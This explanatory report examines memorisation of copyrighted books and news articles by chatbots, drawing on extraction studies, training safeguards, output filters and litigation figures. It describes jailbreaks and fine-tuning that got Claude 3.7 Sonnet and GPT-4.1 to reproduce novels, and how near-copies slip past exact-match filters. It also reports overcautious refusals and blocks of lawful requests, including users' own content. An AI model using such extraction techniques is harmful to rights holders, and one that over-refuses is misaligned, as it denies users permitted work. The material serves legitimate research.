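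Outsiders usually do not know how many parameters a commercial chatbot has or how often a text occurred in its training data, so they cannot use these relations to predict whether it will reproduce a particular book. Researchers could test the relations directly by inserting texts at known frequencies into the training data of base models of several sizes, giving all the models the same refusal training, and comparing what each one reproduces.

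## Whether refusal training removes memorised text or only withholds it

When an aligned model refuses to continue a book, refusal training may have erased the text from its weights or only taught the model to withhold it. The refusal looks the same either way, so researchers try other prompts on the same model. Because prompts don't change the weights, a page that the model refuses to produce under one prompt but later produces under another was still in the weights when it refused.

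Training could also make a memorised text appear much less often in ordinary use without erasing it from the model. If the probability of each correct token in a 50-token passage fell from 0.99 to 0.95, the chance of the model producing the whole passage would fall from 61% to 8%.

### Thirteen books and four chatbots

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that Ahmed and colleagues ran on commercial chatbots in 2025. They tried to extract eleven copyrighted books and two in the public domain, mostly titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, and used a novel from July 2025 as a control. They supplied only a few words from the start of each book. If the reply came close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a known jailbreak on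 those two.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows. Recall here means nv-recall, which counts only long, almost exact passages in the right order. The cost covers the requests to continue.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Recall | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
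| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet first refused to continue the book and then, after the jailbreak, produced nearly all of it. Its refusal training had therefore withheld the text without removing it. The results for Gemini and Grok show that turning a base model into a chatbot can leave most of a novel intact, but they don't test refusals, since neither model refused at the start.

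Thousands of attempts can produce a short matching phrase by luck, but not a passage of 821 words, the longest match from GPT-4.1.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and at least 32% of three other books. Its output for *The Great Gatsby* contained 97.5% of the novel but also repeated long stretches of it. But most runs on the copyrighted books had recall of 10% or lower, and the control yielded nothing.

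Spending more did not reliably produce more text. Claude's run on *A Game of Thrones* cost $124.49, but the longest passage it produced was only 1,091 words. Gemini's runs typically cost less than a dollar.

GPT-4.1's 4.0% is the hardest figure to interpret. It amounts to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. The same thing happened with every other book that yielded any text from GPT-4.1. This could have been because the model had memorised only first chapters, which often circulate as free samples. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues ran a more intensive version of the extraction that started afresh at each chapter and used more of the book's own text, and they recovered more of the books. They also noticed that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one. The weights and the prompt were presumably the same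 both times, so the refusal did not mean that the text was missing.

Grok 3 likewise reproduced *1984* word for word until the 24th request to continue, when it declined, citing respect for the source material.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models. They adjusted the settings separately for each model, mostly reported the run that recovered the most text, and used the jailbreak on only two models. Gemini's recall for the same book varied considerably with the settings. Claude's 95.8% and GPT-4.1's 4.0% therefore don't show that Claude had memorised 24 times as much of the book. The researchers also picked books that another model had memorised. Their results are good evidence that some refusals withhold whole books, but they don't show how many books a typical chatbot withholds.

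### Refusing articles that the model has never seen

A refusal is also poor evidence that a model has memorised anything. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (Freeman, Rippe and colleagues, 2024) shows this, although the models it tested are now old. The study examined the *New York Times*'s allegations using three sets of the newspaper's articles: 99 from Exhibit J, 100 others published by late December 2022, and 90 published after the models' training had ended. It used three prompts of increasing effectiveness, and only the most effective included the opening of the article.

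The measurements exclude any article for which the model refused, returned nothing usable, or had its response blocked by an output filter. The table gives the share of articles excluded for the weakest and strongest prompts.

| Model and prompt | Exhibit J articles | Other older articles | Articles from after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, weakest | 53% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4, strongest | 69% | 4% | 0% |
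| Claude 3 Opus, weakest | 73% | 83% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Opus, strongest | 36% | 15% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, weakest | 45% | 68% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, strongest | 23% | 18% | 14% |

With the weakest prompt, Claude 3 Opus gave no usable answer for two-thirds of the articles written after its training ended. It could not have memorised them, so it had nothing to withhold. Freeman and colleagues think Anthropic had trained the model to decline requests for copyrighted text, and the refusals seem to have depended on the kind of request rather than on whether the model had memorised the text.

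When Opus did answer, it returned a fair amount of text. Its exact matches with the ordinary older articles were longer on average than GPT-4's matches with any of the three sets. Someone who tried only the weakest prompt would have seen Opus fail on 83% of those articles and might have concluded that it had little memorised text to return.

GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern. Its responses were missing for more than half of the Exhibit J articles but almost none of the others, and the missing share rose as the prompts became more effective. Freeman and colleagues attribute this mainly to OpenAI's output filter, which blocks long word-for-word matches. If they are right, the missing responses are evidence that GPT-4 had memorised the articles, whereas those from Opus were mostly refusals, which do not show whether it had memorised them.

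Freeman and colleagues could not reproduce the near-exact copies, about 2,000 characters long, that the newspaper had alleged. They measured the longest run of characters that the output shared with each article. For GPT-4 with the strongest prompt, this averaged 70 characters for the Exhibit J articles, 31 for the other older articles and 27 for the new ones. With the weakest prompt, the averages were 65, 33 and 29. Seventy characters is about a dozen words, too few to prove that the model memorised any one article, but the gap between the sets is informative.

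They suggest that OpenAI may have changed the model since the lawsuit, or that the newspaper's exhibit omitted part of its prompt or used different settings. The filter could also explain much of the difference. With the strongest prompt, the 70-character average covers only about 31 of the 99 articles, and the blocked responses were the ones most likely to contain long copies. The average therefore probably understates what GPT-4 generated. A user would have received fewer than 70 characters per article on average, because a blocked response delivers nothing.

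OpenAI's models returned less memorised text than those from Meta, Mistral and Anthropic. Freeman and colleagues think OpenAI's aggressive filtering is the likely reason, so the result doesn't show whether its models had memorised less. They also found that longer openings did not consistently produce longer matches, unlike in the GPT-Neo experiments. Blocked responses may partly explain this in GPT-4, but the other models showed the same pattern.

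### Prompts other than the original opening

An aligned model can also score low on a memorisation test without refusing, because it tends to respond to the opening of a text instead of continuing it. In *Alpaca Against Vicuna*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) investigated how much memorised text the standard prefix test misses for this reason. They used one language model to write and improve prompts for another, aiming to bring the second model's output closer to a known training text. They mainly tested Alpaca, Vicuna and Tulu, three instruction-tuned models built on Llama 1.

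The study scored outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, with gaps of any length allowed. In the instruction-tuned models, the study's prompts produced 23.7% more overlap with the training text, in relative terms, than prefix prompts did. Averaged over the three Llama-based models and five kinds of text, the score rose from about 0.19 with prefix prompts to 0.24. For 500-token samples of code, Tulu's score rose from 0.25 to 0.36, while Vicuna's score on general web pages barely changed.

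With prefix prompts alone, the instruction-tuned models seemed to reveal less training text than their base models. With the new prompts, they revealed 12.4% more than the base models. This supports the idea that instruction tuning makes memorised text harder to reach with an ordinary prefix, but it doesn't show that an aligned model has memorised more than its base model. Kassem and colleagues searched for good prompts for the aligned models and compared the results with those from mostly standard prompts on the base models. They say their findings do not mean that instruction-tuned models regurgitate more or are more vulnerable.

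The overlap score is also a weak measure of memorisation. When Kassem and colleagues tested their method on books, the score was 23.3 out of 100 for books in the training data and 16.7 for books that were not, so most of it came from things like common words and a shared subject. The difference of 6.6 points is some evidence of memorisation, but the output is too inexact for anyone to read a book from it. In the study's illustration, the model mostly retells a Harry Potter scene in different words.

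The prompts could also have revealed part of the answer, since they were normally optimised using the whole target text. Kassem and colleagues penalised prompts that overlapped with the part they wanted the model to reproduce, and they got similar results when they built the prompts from the opening alone. These precautions are reasonable, but they don't replace the comparison with unseen text that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues recommend.

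The same problem affects a test on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Prefix prompts produced 10.2% overlap with 300 passages from the series, and the new prompts produced 23.6%. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the forgetting was vulnerable to the new prompts. They may be right, but their method had also produced 16.7% overlap with books that were not in the training data, well above 10.2%. Much of the increase could therefore have come from prompts that described the scenes better.

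The study also measured refusals. Given openings from the same 300 passages, GPT-4 refused 13.65% of the time and GPT-4o 26.19%, but neither refused when given the study's own prompts. A model that answers does not necessarily reproduce the text, however. On a separate set of books and *Times* articles, GPT-4o's overlap averaged about 25%, double what plain requests produced but close to the method's scores elsewhere.

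### Training that reverses alignment

If an aligned model reproduces a book after further training on other material, it must have learned the words earlier. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported two attacks that undid alignment and recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models. Cooper, who worked on that study, points out that fine-tuning ChatGPT produced a different model from the one most people used. Fine-tuning results are therefore better evidence of what the original weights contained than of what ordinary users would receive.

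Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that further training restored verbatim recall in Llama 3.1 405B. Coverage of the tested books, the disputed measure that counts matches as short as five words, was up to 92% in the base model, 10.5–24.5% in the aligned version and 49.7–80.3% after the extra training. The paper now includes a control that compares books with output written for unrelated books, which scored 11.1% on average. The aligned model's lowest scores are therefore indistinguishable from chance, while the scores after further training are far above it. The control doesn't fully answer Cooper's objection, because it cannot detect words that a model pieced together from a prompt about the right book.

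The current version also gives the match lengths that Cooper had found missing. After the extra training on one novelist's books, about 77% of the covered words in tests on other authors' books were in matches of only five to nine words, which supports his complaint about the headline figures. But for GPT-4o and Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the book. Before the extra training, GPT-4o had produced no match longer than 26 words for any of the 81 books tested. For *Coraline*, at least, it is hard to see how the earlier alignment could have removed the text.

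Llama's scores did not return to 92%. Alignment may have damaged part of what the base model had memorised, or the extra training may have failed to recover all the text the model still retained. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether newer models have less to withhold

A refusal or a short match might also mean that the model never memorised much of the text. *Position* (2025), a paper about privacy, argues that researchers have overstated the danger of verbatim memorisation. It says that developers now usually train on vast, varied collections in large batches, with few passes through the data, which greatly dilutes memorisation. It also says that exact extraction typically requires a good deal of repetition, and that text seen fewer than four times poses no significant risk. The experiments with inserted texts described earlier support part of this, since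 models memorised a text less well when the number of copies stayed the same but the rest of the training data was larger.

GPT-4's results for ordinary news articles fit this explanation. Freeman and colleagues had to leave out only 3–4% of the articles, so refusals and filters withheld very little. The average match was only four characters longer than for articles the model had never seen. Better prompts might have extracted more, but the simplest interpretation is that GPT-4 had memorised little of a typical *Times* article.

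The argument is much weaker for popular books and widely copied articles. These can occur hundreds of times in the training data, so the remark about fewer than four copies doesn't apply to them. Newer models also don't always memorise less of them, as the two Llama models' results for *Harry Potter* showed. The filter apparently blocked so many of GPT-4's responses that the failure to reproduce the newspaper's strongest examples doesn't show that the model had lost those articles.

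Refusal training could still weaken some memorised text, as the aligned Gemma 3 27B's poorer recall of figures suggests. But the three aligned models that Satvaty and colleagues tested each had hundreds of extractable passages, by a measure that does not depend on whether the model refuses. The study did not test the base versions, so we don't know how many passages instruction tuning had weakened.

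Searches found no extraction test of a model released in 2026. The book experiments used chatbots from 2025, and the *Times* experiments used older ones. If a current model refuses to recite a novel, the published evidence makes it reasonable to suspect that the model still has the text memorised, especially if earlier models did. But the developer may have removed duplicates from the training data or left the book out altogether, and an outsider who sees only the refusal can't tell.

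The closest recent evidence comes from *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test of how well models judge their own certainty. Most refusals came from OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 family, and many of them were refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Anthropic's models and the newer Gemini 3 family almost never refused. The test did not measure memorisation, so the drop in refusals from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 doesn't show how much text either family had memorised. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had continued whole chapters of novels on request, so a model family that refuses one kind of request for copyrighted text may comply with another.

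## How providers try to prevent reproduction, and how well it works

Refusals are one of several safeguards against the reproduction of memorised text. A developer can also remove text before training, change how the model learns from it, give the model standing instructions, check its answers with separate software, or withdraw the model. Only the steps taken before and during training limit what a model memorises, and the others mostly leave the text in the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that whether such a model regurgitates the text depends on the design of the whole system.

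OpenAI's brief in the authors' case, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes four kinds of safeguard: removing duplicates, adjusting pretraining, training models to refuse, and filtering their output. OpenAI calls them "highly effective", both separately and together, but gives figures only for their combined effect.

### Removing text before training

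Deduplication removes repeated text from training data, because repetition causes much memorisation. OpenAI says it has removed duplicates since at least 2019, when it was working on GPT-2. For GPT-3 it added "fuzzy" matching to find near-copies. For later models it also searched for phrases that recur inside otherwise different documents, such as a passage that many book reviews quote. Comparing whole documents would miss these repeats.

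OpenAI doesn't report how much any of this reduced memorisation. The early version evidently left a good deal of it, since Carlini and colleagues found hundreds of memorised passages in GPT-2. The best figures come from Lee and colleagues, whose models trained on deduplicated data copied about a tenth as much training text when unprompted as a model trained on the original data.

Deduplication can make a model worse at reciting texts that people may want it to know by heart. OpenAI concedes that nothing in pretraining lets a model distinguish text repeated because it is part of the language, such as idioms and public-domain texts, from text repeated because a copyrighted book is popular. Deduplication doesn't make this distinction either. If a developer kept only one copy of the Gettysburg Address in the training data, the model would probably recite it less reliably. The developer could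 exempt public-domain works, but would first have to identify them among billions of web pages.

A developer can also leave out whole sources. OpenAI says that of the seven models in the authors' case, only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were trained on books downloaded from Library Genesis, a pirate site. But the later models were trained on other websites, including pages from Common Crawl, and OpenAI accepts that some or all of the authors' books, or portions of them, exist on those sites. Leaving out Library Genesis therefore removed one source of complete books, but not all of their text.

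Website owners can ask for exclusion through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may not collect a site's pages. Developers who respect these files usually apply the rules in force when the crawler visited, so they may still train on pages collected years before the owner opted out. The developers of *Apertus*, the open models trained with the goldfish loss, instead applied the permissions of January 2025 to all their earlier web data. They kept this retroactive rule for the next version, described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

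The amount of data such a policy removes depends mainly on how it treats sites whose owners have expressed no preference. For MINT-1T, a large collection that includes images, excluding only the sites that had opted out would remove about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites listed in an existing database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%. The developers do not say how much memorisation either rule would prevent. An opt-out also covers only the owner's website, so if a newspaper opts out, copies of its articles on other people's sites stay in the data unless those owners opt out too.

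### Changing the training objective

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed a way to train on a text without teaching the model to recite it. In ordinary training, every token contributes to the error that training tries to reduce. The goldfish loss skips some of them:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

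where Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads a skipped token as context for the words after it, but training never corrects its prediction of that token. When it later tries to reproduce the passage, it has to guess at each skipped position, and a wrong guess usually takes the output away from the original.

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a calculation. A model that gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999 would reproduce a 256-token passage 77% of the time. If training skipped one token in three, and the model guesses those with a probability of 0.95, the chance falls to about 1%. For a 16-token phrase, the same change only lowers the chance from 98% to 75%. The method therefore interferes much more with long passages than with short phrases, which suits a developer who wants the model to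 know names and idioms.

Training has to skip the same tokens each time a passage recurs. If it skipped tokens at random, the model would learn from one copy the tokens it had missed in another, and eventually the whole passage. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the preceding tokens into a number, to decide whether to skip the next one. The same preceding tokens always give the same decision. Their main design uses the 13 preceding tokens. They warn that with only seven, a model might never learn that "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" ends with "Power".

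In an extreme test, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. With ordinary training it memorised 84 of them word for word. With the goldfish loss, which skips some of the tokens, it memorised none. In a more realistic test, they repeated 2,000 Wikipedia passages 50 times among 20 billion tokens of training text. When the loss skipped a third or a quarter of tokens, the overlap between the model's output and the true text was mostly no greater than for a model that had never trained on the passages.

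The method also works in larger models and with far fewer skipped tokens. Xu and colleagues skipped only 2% of tokens when training an 8-billion-parameter model. For excerpts with 128 copies, most overlap scores were above 0.95 after ordinary training but stayed below 0.4 with the goldfish loss, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Performance on standard benchmarks did not suffer. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that when models of 70 billion and 405 billion parameters were trained further on Wikipedia with half the tokens skipped, exact recall fell to about the level for pages left out of that training. It rose slightly in the larger model, probably because the model had already memorised some of the skipped tokens in its original training, which the goldfish loss can't undo.

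Apertus is the largest test of the goldfish loss, with 15 trillion tokens of training data and 2% of tokens skipped. Even for excerpts inserted 128 times, the longest exact match in the 70-billion-parameter model's output averaged 1.3% of the true continuation, compared with 1.0% for unseen excerpts. The goldfish loss may not fully explain this result, because the amount of other training text may also have helped. To separate the two effects, the developers would have needed a model of the same size trained on the same data without the goldfish loss.

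The average also doesn't show some failures. Of 10,672 excerpts tested, 22 had overlap scores of at least 0.7, and all 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works exist on the web in many versions with different line breaks. A different line break changes the preceding tokens, so the hash function skips different words in each version, and the model can learn the words skipped in one version from another.

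The developers drew their excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly public-domain books, so the test could not show whether Apertus had memorised a modern bestseller, whose reproduction could reduce sales. A novel that circulates in many slightly different pirated copies could defeat the hash in the same way. The method is weakest for popular texts, which models are also most likely to memorise.

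Skipping tokens raises training costs because the model learns from less of each page. A model that skips a quarter of the tokens has to process about a third more text to learn from as many as an ordinary model does. If it skips 2%, it needs about 2% more text. Hans and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of model on most benchmarks.

OpenAI does not list the goldfish loss among its measures. It says it avoids training on an excerpt a second time until it has used the rest of the training set, but a model can still train on every copy of a passage that occurs there 300 times. OpenAI also uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. It says these encourage a model to learn general patterns, but gives no figures for their effect on memorisation. Hans and colleagues cite earlier research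 that found both techniques insufficient to prevent memorisation.

### Teaching the model to refuse

A developer can apply refusal training to a model that has already memorised a text, without repeating pretraining. OpenAI says it trains its models to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted content, and that it improved the technique throughout 2023 and 2024. It also says the training was "enormously successful" in its internal evaluations, but doesn't give a refusal rate or describe the requests it tested. A model could pass an evaluation that uses only plain requests and still reproduce the text for someone determined to get it, as two chatbots did in the study by Ahmed and colleagues.

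Refusals also block lawful requests. A model has to infer from the wording of a request whether the answer would infringe copyright, and it may have no information about when the work was published or who is asking. A critic who wants to quote three lines in a review can look much like someone collecting a free copy. Freeman and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus mostly gave no usable answer even for news articles that it could not have memorised.

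For models with public weights, refusals offer little protection, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. The Apertus developers say this is why they concentrated on filtering the training data. They did not try to make their models resist jailbreaks, and left that to whoever builds a product on the models.

### System instructions

Providers can also put instructions at the start of every conversation, such as to summarise long works and quote only briefly. These system instructions are part of the model's input, so they change the probability of each next word without changing the weights. A provider can rewrite them in an afternoon. The instructions can also include distinctions that are difficult to build into a filter, such as allowing a full poem by Keats but only a line or two by a living poet.

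The model may not always follow system instructions. Good instructions can reduce copying in everyday conversations on average, but preventing the worst cases takes stronger measures. The provider's instructions also apply only where it controls the whole input. A company that builds its own product on a model usually writes its own instructions, and someone running downloaded weights can leave them out. OpenAI doesn't include system instructions among its four safeguards against regurgitation, so its brief provides no evidence of how well they work.

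### Filters on the finished answer

OpenAI says it can't feasibly check every answer against the hundreds of billions or trillions of words in its training data, so its output filter is a Bloom filter. This is a compact way to record which sequences belong to a collection without storing them. The filter starts as a long row of zeros. For each protected sequence, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the software sets those positions to one. To check a sequence from an answer, the software uses the same hash functions to find its positions. If any position is still zero, the sequence is definitely not in the collection. If all are ones, it probably is, though other sequences may have set them.

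With m positions, n stored sequences and h hash functions, the chance of such a coincidence is roughly

(1 − e^(−hn/m))^h.

With ten positions per sequence and seven hash functions, the chance of a false match is about 0.8% per check. An answer of 500 words contains nearly 500 overlapping sequences, so about 98% of answers of that length that contain none of the stored sequences would still trigger at least one false match. With 30 positions per sequence and 21 hash functions, the chance drops to about one in two million per check. This makes the filter reliable, but covering a trillion sequences would take nearly four terabytes of memory.

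OpenAI avoids this by indexing only a subset of its training data. It ran internal tests to find the sequences its models were most likely to regurgitate and put those in the filter. This is a sensible use of limited space, but the filter can't block a memorised passage that the tests did not find.

The other weakness of exact matching has been public for years. As Hans and colleagues recount, Ippolito and colleagues proposed in 2022 that developers use a Bloom filter to detect memorised text as a model generates it. Hans and colleagues add that this approach can miss near-duplicates. Suppose a filter stores every run of six consecutive words from this invented sentence:

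*The lighthouse keeper counted eleven gulls on the railing before breakfast.*

The sentence contains six such runs, and all of them include the word "gulls". If a model writes "seagulls" instead, none of the six runs matches, although ten of the eleven words are the same and in the same order. Models make substitutions like this without being asked to, as GPT-4 did in the *New York Times*'s taxi example.

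A looser filter would catch the seagulls but would also block innocent text. A filter that blocked any three-word match would block "She left her coat on the railing before breakfast". One that ignored a single changed word could block a weather forecast that differed from an older one only in the name of a town. Recipes, contracts and computer code could also be blocked this way. In the Wikipedia test by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, lucky guesses at unseen text were far more common over ten tokens than over 50, so a filter set to ten tokens would block many sentences that the model had not copied.

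A longer minimum match length lets short quotations through, but it also lets through long copies with scattered errors. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that counting near-verbatim outputs reveals significantly more extraction than counting exact ones.

Google's equivalent is called the recitation check. Google's developer reference lists one field that gives the reason a model stopped writing and another that can hold citation information about recited text. The citation field allows a milder response than blocking, because a product can use it to show the user where a passage came from. When the check stops an answer, the reason given in Google's documentation is that "the content potentially contains copyright violations".

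Google's users report that the check stops legitimate work. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas was trying to translate pages from their own website, and the check cited only that website as a source. A reply on Google's developer forum said the check could not be bypassed. *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* describes a user who uploaded their own documents to search and summarise them, and repeatedly got a cut-off answer or none at all. The usage data suggested that the model had still consumed a significant number of tokens. In *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, a request for a short piece of database code set off the check.

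People post on forums when something breaks, so these complaints can't be used to estimate how often the check wrongly flags text. But they illustrate a problem that better matching wouldn't solve, because the software can't determine whether the person asking owns the matched text or has permission to use it. A provider can reduce these errors by leaving public-domain works out of its index, but it has no comparable list of its users' own writing to leave out.

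In these documents, neither company reports the effect of its filter alone. Freeman and colleagues recorded blocked GPT-4 responses, which suggest that OpenAI's filter stopped a lot of text from the newspaper's exhibit. Google's check interrupted some of Ahmed and colleagues' early runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the researchers still recovered most of a novel.

### What OpenAI's combined figure measures

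OpenAI's expert searched 95 million ChatGPT outputs, from 20 million conversations, for text from the 212 books listed in the authors' lawsuit. He found 14 verbatim or nearly verbatim passages. Twelve were no longer than 32 words, and the other two were 67 and 122 words long. OpenAI gives the rate as 0.00007%, or about one in 1.4 million conversations. The authors searched a larger, overlapping sample of 108 million conversations and found 31 instances, or one in 3.5 million.

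Both sides' counts are so low that it is hard to argue ChatGPT regularly gave its users long passages from these books. But the counts don't measure how much the safeguards contributed, because most users never ask for a page of a particular novel. To measure that, OpenAI would have to send the same requests to the same model with a safeguard switched on and then off. Testing each safeguard this way would also show which ones prevent enough copying to justify the blocked quotations and refused requests. Outsiders can't run this experiment on ChatGPT, and OpenAI doesn't report one in its brief. Logs from before the company introduced its filter could serve as a rough substitute.

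### Withdrawing a model, and the warning of September 2025

If every other safeguard fails, a provider can take a model out of service. This stops the public from extracting text from that model through the provider, but it also ends every legitimate use of it. It does not work for models with downloadable weights, since the provider can't recall the copies. The replacement may also have memorised the same books if it trained on similar data. Some evidence suggests that models from different companies do memorise the same books. After Liu and colleagues gave them extra training, models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all had 41–42% coverage of Min Jin Lee's *Free Food for Millionaires*, compared with a baseline of about 7%. But these scores include matches as short as five words, and the longest match from any of the three models was 65 words.

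Ahmed and colleagues discovered in August 2025 that the procedure in their study of books worked. On 9 September they notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI of the results and of their plan to publish them. The paper records acknowledgements from all of them except xAI. The researchers then waited 90 days, following a practice from software security that gives a company time to fix a flaw before outsiders learn about it.

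On 29 November the researchers noticed that people could no longer select Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's Claude interface. They don't say that Anthropic withdrew it because of their warning, and companies routinely retire older models. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems they had tested. They published their findings in January 2026.

Ninety days is long enough for a provider to add passages to an output filter or rewrite a system instruction. Removing the books from a model's weights would probably have taken longer, because it would have meant cleaning the training set, pretraining a large model again and testing it.

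The study drew attention partly because it conflicted with what AI companies had told regulators. A February 2026 news report, *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data*, compared its findings with a 2023 letter in which Google told the US Copyright Office that there was "no copy of the training data" in the model itself. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, told the reporters there was growing evidence that memorisation is "a bigger thing than previously believed".

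OpenAI described its safeguards as highly effective in September 2026, after the study, but did not address the study directly. The OpenAI model that Ahmed and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1, is not one of the models in the authors' lawsuit.

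## How much the effort behind an extraction should count

OpenAI's case that copying is rare rests mainly on the figures in its September 2026 brief against the news publishers. The table lists these figures as OpenAI reports them, including results from tests that the publishers' experts ran.

| Test | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim copies, or 0.00012% | conversations |
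| OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 random works | none in more than 68,000 outputs | outputs |
| OpenAI's expert sent over 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 random works | 2.3% on average | the text of each work |
| Publishers' experts sent over 250 million prompts | some text from under 2.6% | works |
| The same 250 million prompts | under 4.4% on average | the text of each work that yielded any |

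### Five results, several denominators

These percentages are shares of different things, so they don't belong on one scale. Suppose a newspaper sues over 1,000 articles, and a chatbot has memorised exactly one of them. It recites that article in full whenever a user supplies the opening, which happens in three of every ten million conversations. The same chatbot then copies text in 0.00003% of conversations and from 0.1% of the articles, and a tester can recover 100% of the memorised article.

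The relevant figure depends on the legal issue. A publisher's lost sales depend on how many conversations contain copies. Damages may depend on the number of works because, according to PayAuthors, the publishers argue that statutory damages are calculated per article. Whether a model contains a copy of a particular article depends on how much of that article someone can extract from it.

Even the rates from log searches may be based on different numbers of conversations. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found rates from 0.00011%, for the *Times* and the *Daily News* group, down to 0.000002%, for The Intercept. In 20 million conversations, the lower rate would be 0.4 of a conversation, so it must come from a larger collection. It would fit two copies in 108 million conversations, the number the book authors searched in their case.

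According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the 20 million conversations represent tens of billions. Even at OpenAI's low rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim copies. Most would probably be short, since the longest verbatim passages OpenAI mentions from these searches had 29 and 43 words. The standard memorisation test needs about 37 words, so many of the 24 copies may be too short to prove that the model had memorised anything.

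The 2.6% upper limit on the share of works needs similar care. PPC Land reports that the *Times* alone asserts 6,030,928 articles, and 2.6% of those would be nearly 157,000. The publishers together assert 10.8 million works, but OpenAI says the publishers' experts believe it trained on only 6.3 million of them. A model can hardly have memorised an article it never trained on, and as a share of the 6.3 million, the upper limit would rise to roughly 4.5%.

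The 250 million prompts sound like an overwhelming effort, but spread evenly over 10.8 million works they come to about 23 prompts each. OpenAI's expert used nearly 500 prompts for each of his 19 works, and he seems to have recovered more. His average was 2.3% of a work's text. If we include the works that yielded nothing, the publishers' experts averaged at most

0.026 × 0.044 ≈ 0.0011,

or 0.11%. This comparison is rough. The experts may have counted matches differently or concentrated on some of the works, and one work recovered at 44% would be enough to give 19 works an average of 2.3%. But it does suggest that the total number of prompts is a poor measure of how hard anyone tried on a particular article.

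OpenAI's figures support its claim that the kind of prompt matters. If experts could extract text from 2.6% of the works, a random sample of 710 should include about 18 such works. OpenAI's expert sent prompts about all 710 and got no copied text.

### The dispute over the 20 million conversations

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost, and the two sides settled on 20 million. The News Plaintiffs don't say in their July 2026 motion for sanctions which dates the smaller sample covers, though the same two years seem likely. If so, the sample contains nothing from models released in 2025 or 2026. It probably also mixes conversations from before and after OpenAI introduced its output filter, so 0.00012% would be an average over changing models and safeguards.

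OpenAI then resisted handing over the 20 million conversations. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) said the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the claims about outputs. Up to 2,000 could therefore be relevant, many more than the 24 with verbatim copies. The publishers also complain about close summaries and about articles that ChatGPT fetches from the web, neither of which is evidence of memorisation. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample anyway, reasoning that conversations without the publishers' content could be relevant to fair use. This makes sense, because nobody can calculate a rate from the copies alone. Judge Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

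The publishers have asked Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They allege that the company replaced 10% of the conversations they had selected, partly because it kept deleting logs after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. They also say it deleted billions of other conversations, including temporary chats and chats that users had erased. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the *Daily News*, accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence". OpenAI didn't immediately respond to their request for comment.

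The replaced conversations are unlikely to explain the low rate on their own. If the two million missing conversations had contained copies ten times as often as the others, the expert would have found about 46 copies instead of 24. For the overall rate to reach one in 10,000, about one in every 1,000 missing conversations would have had to contain a copy.

The 24 that OpenAI's expert found could be an undercount, because he searched the sample as the company had produced it, with redactions. OpenAI first produced the sample with 19 billion redactions, an average of 950 per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed in January 2026, but the publishers say it still hid names and web domains. News articles are full of names, and a search for verbatim text can miss a passage if software has removed a name from the middle of it. The public documents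 don't show how large the undercount might be.

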